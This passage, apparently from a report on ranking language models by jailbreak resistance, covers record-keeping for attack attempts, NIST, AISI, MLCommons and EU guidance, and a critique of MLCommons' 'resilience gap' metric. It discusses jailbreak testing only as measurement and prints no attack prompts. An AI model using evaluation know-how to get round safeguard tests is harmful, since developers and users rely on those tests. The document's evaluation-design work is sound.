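The most complete record is a file with one row per attempt. Each row would list the model, a code for the request, the attack type and its settings, the attempt number, each judge's verdict, and whether the model returned anything. Outsiders could then compare the models on the same requests, account for repeated responses, and see how the ranking changes with a stricter judge. These analyses don't require the text of the jailbreaks or the harmful responses, which testers have good reason to withhold.

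Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the definition of the success rate unclear and omit its calculation from the published code. They had to run new experiments to re-examine earlier comparisons because the saved data were not detailed enough.

Publishers of rankings sometimes have reasons to withhold more information. The MLCommons consortium tested publicly available systems for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* but removed their names from the results. The release could show how well current systems resist jailbreaks in general, but could not help a buyer choose between them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, notes that developers, outside testers and public agencies disclose different things because they have different interests. It proposes reporting principles that would apply to all of them.

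### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

The guidance from NIST, AISI and MLCommons sets no minimum number of attack types for a claim that one model is more robust than another. Most of it concerns related tasks, and following it is voluntary.

NIST's main document on running tests is AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also published a list of open research questions, including how procedures for comparing several models should differ from those for testing one. In that list, NIST notes that many reports ignore uncertainty when they compare models.

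The NIST centre behind this work has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre's latest draft, open for comments until 22 February 2027, covers "uplift" (how much AI adds to what people can do).

The International Network builds on NIST's draft and comes closer to the designs described here. It advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start testing, to use power analysis to check whether they have enough test items, and to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It also notes that more varied items support broader conclusions. But it explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, the two subjects most important to a jailbreak ranking.

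AISI's principles cover safeguards, but they are written for a developer who has to show that its own safeguards are good enough. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. AISI wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or review it. None of these steps requires the developer to compare its model with another company's.

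MLCommons is the only one of the three with a standard procedure for jailbreak tests, which it describes in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The tester measures how safely a system responds to ordinary harmful requests, then applies a standard set of attacks and scores the responses by the same criteria. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap.

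This isolates the effect of the attacks, but it is a poor basis for ranking models. A system that gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 6% of attacks has a gap of 4 points. A system with rates of 20% and 22% has a gap of 2 points, so it would look more resilient even though attacks succeed against it almost four times as often. In the consortium's later test of eight open models, the gap was negative for three of the larger ones. A ranking should therefore use the success rate under attack and report the gap beside it.

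The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter standards for evidence. As the International Network notes, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, where attackers can use any type of attack.
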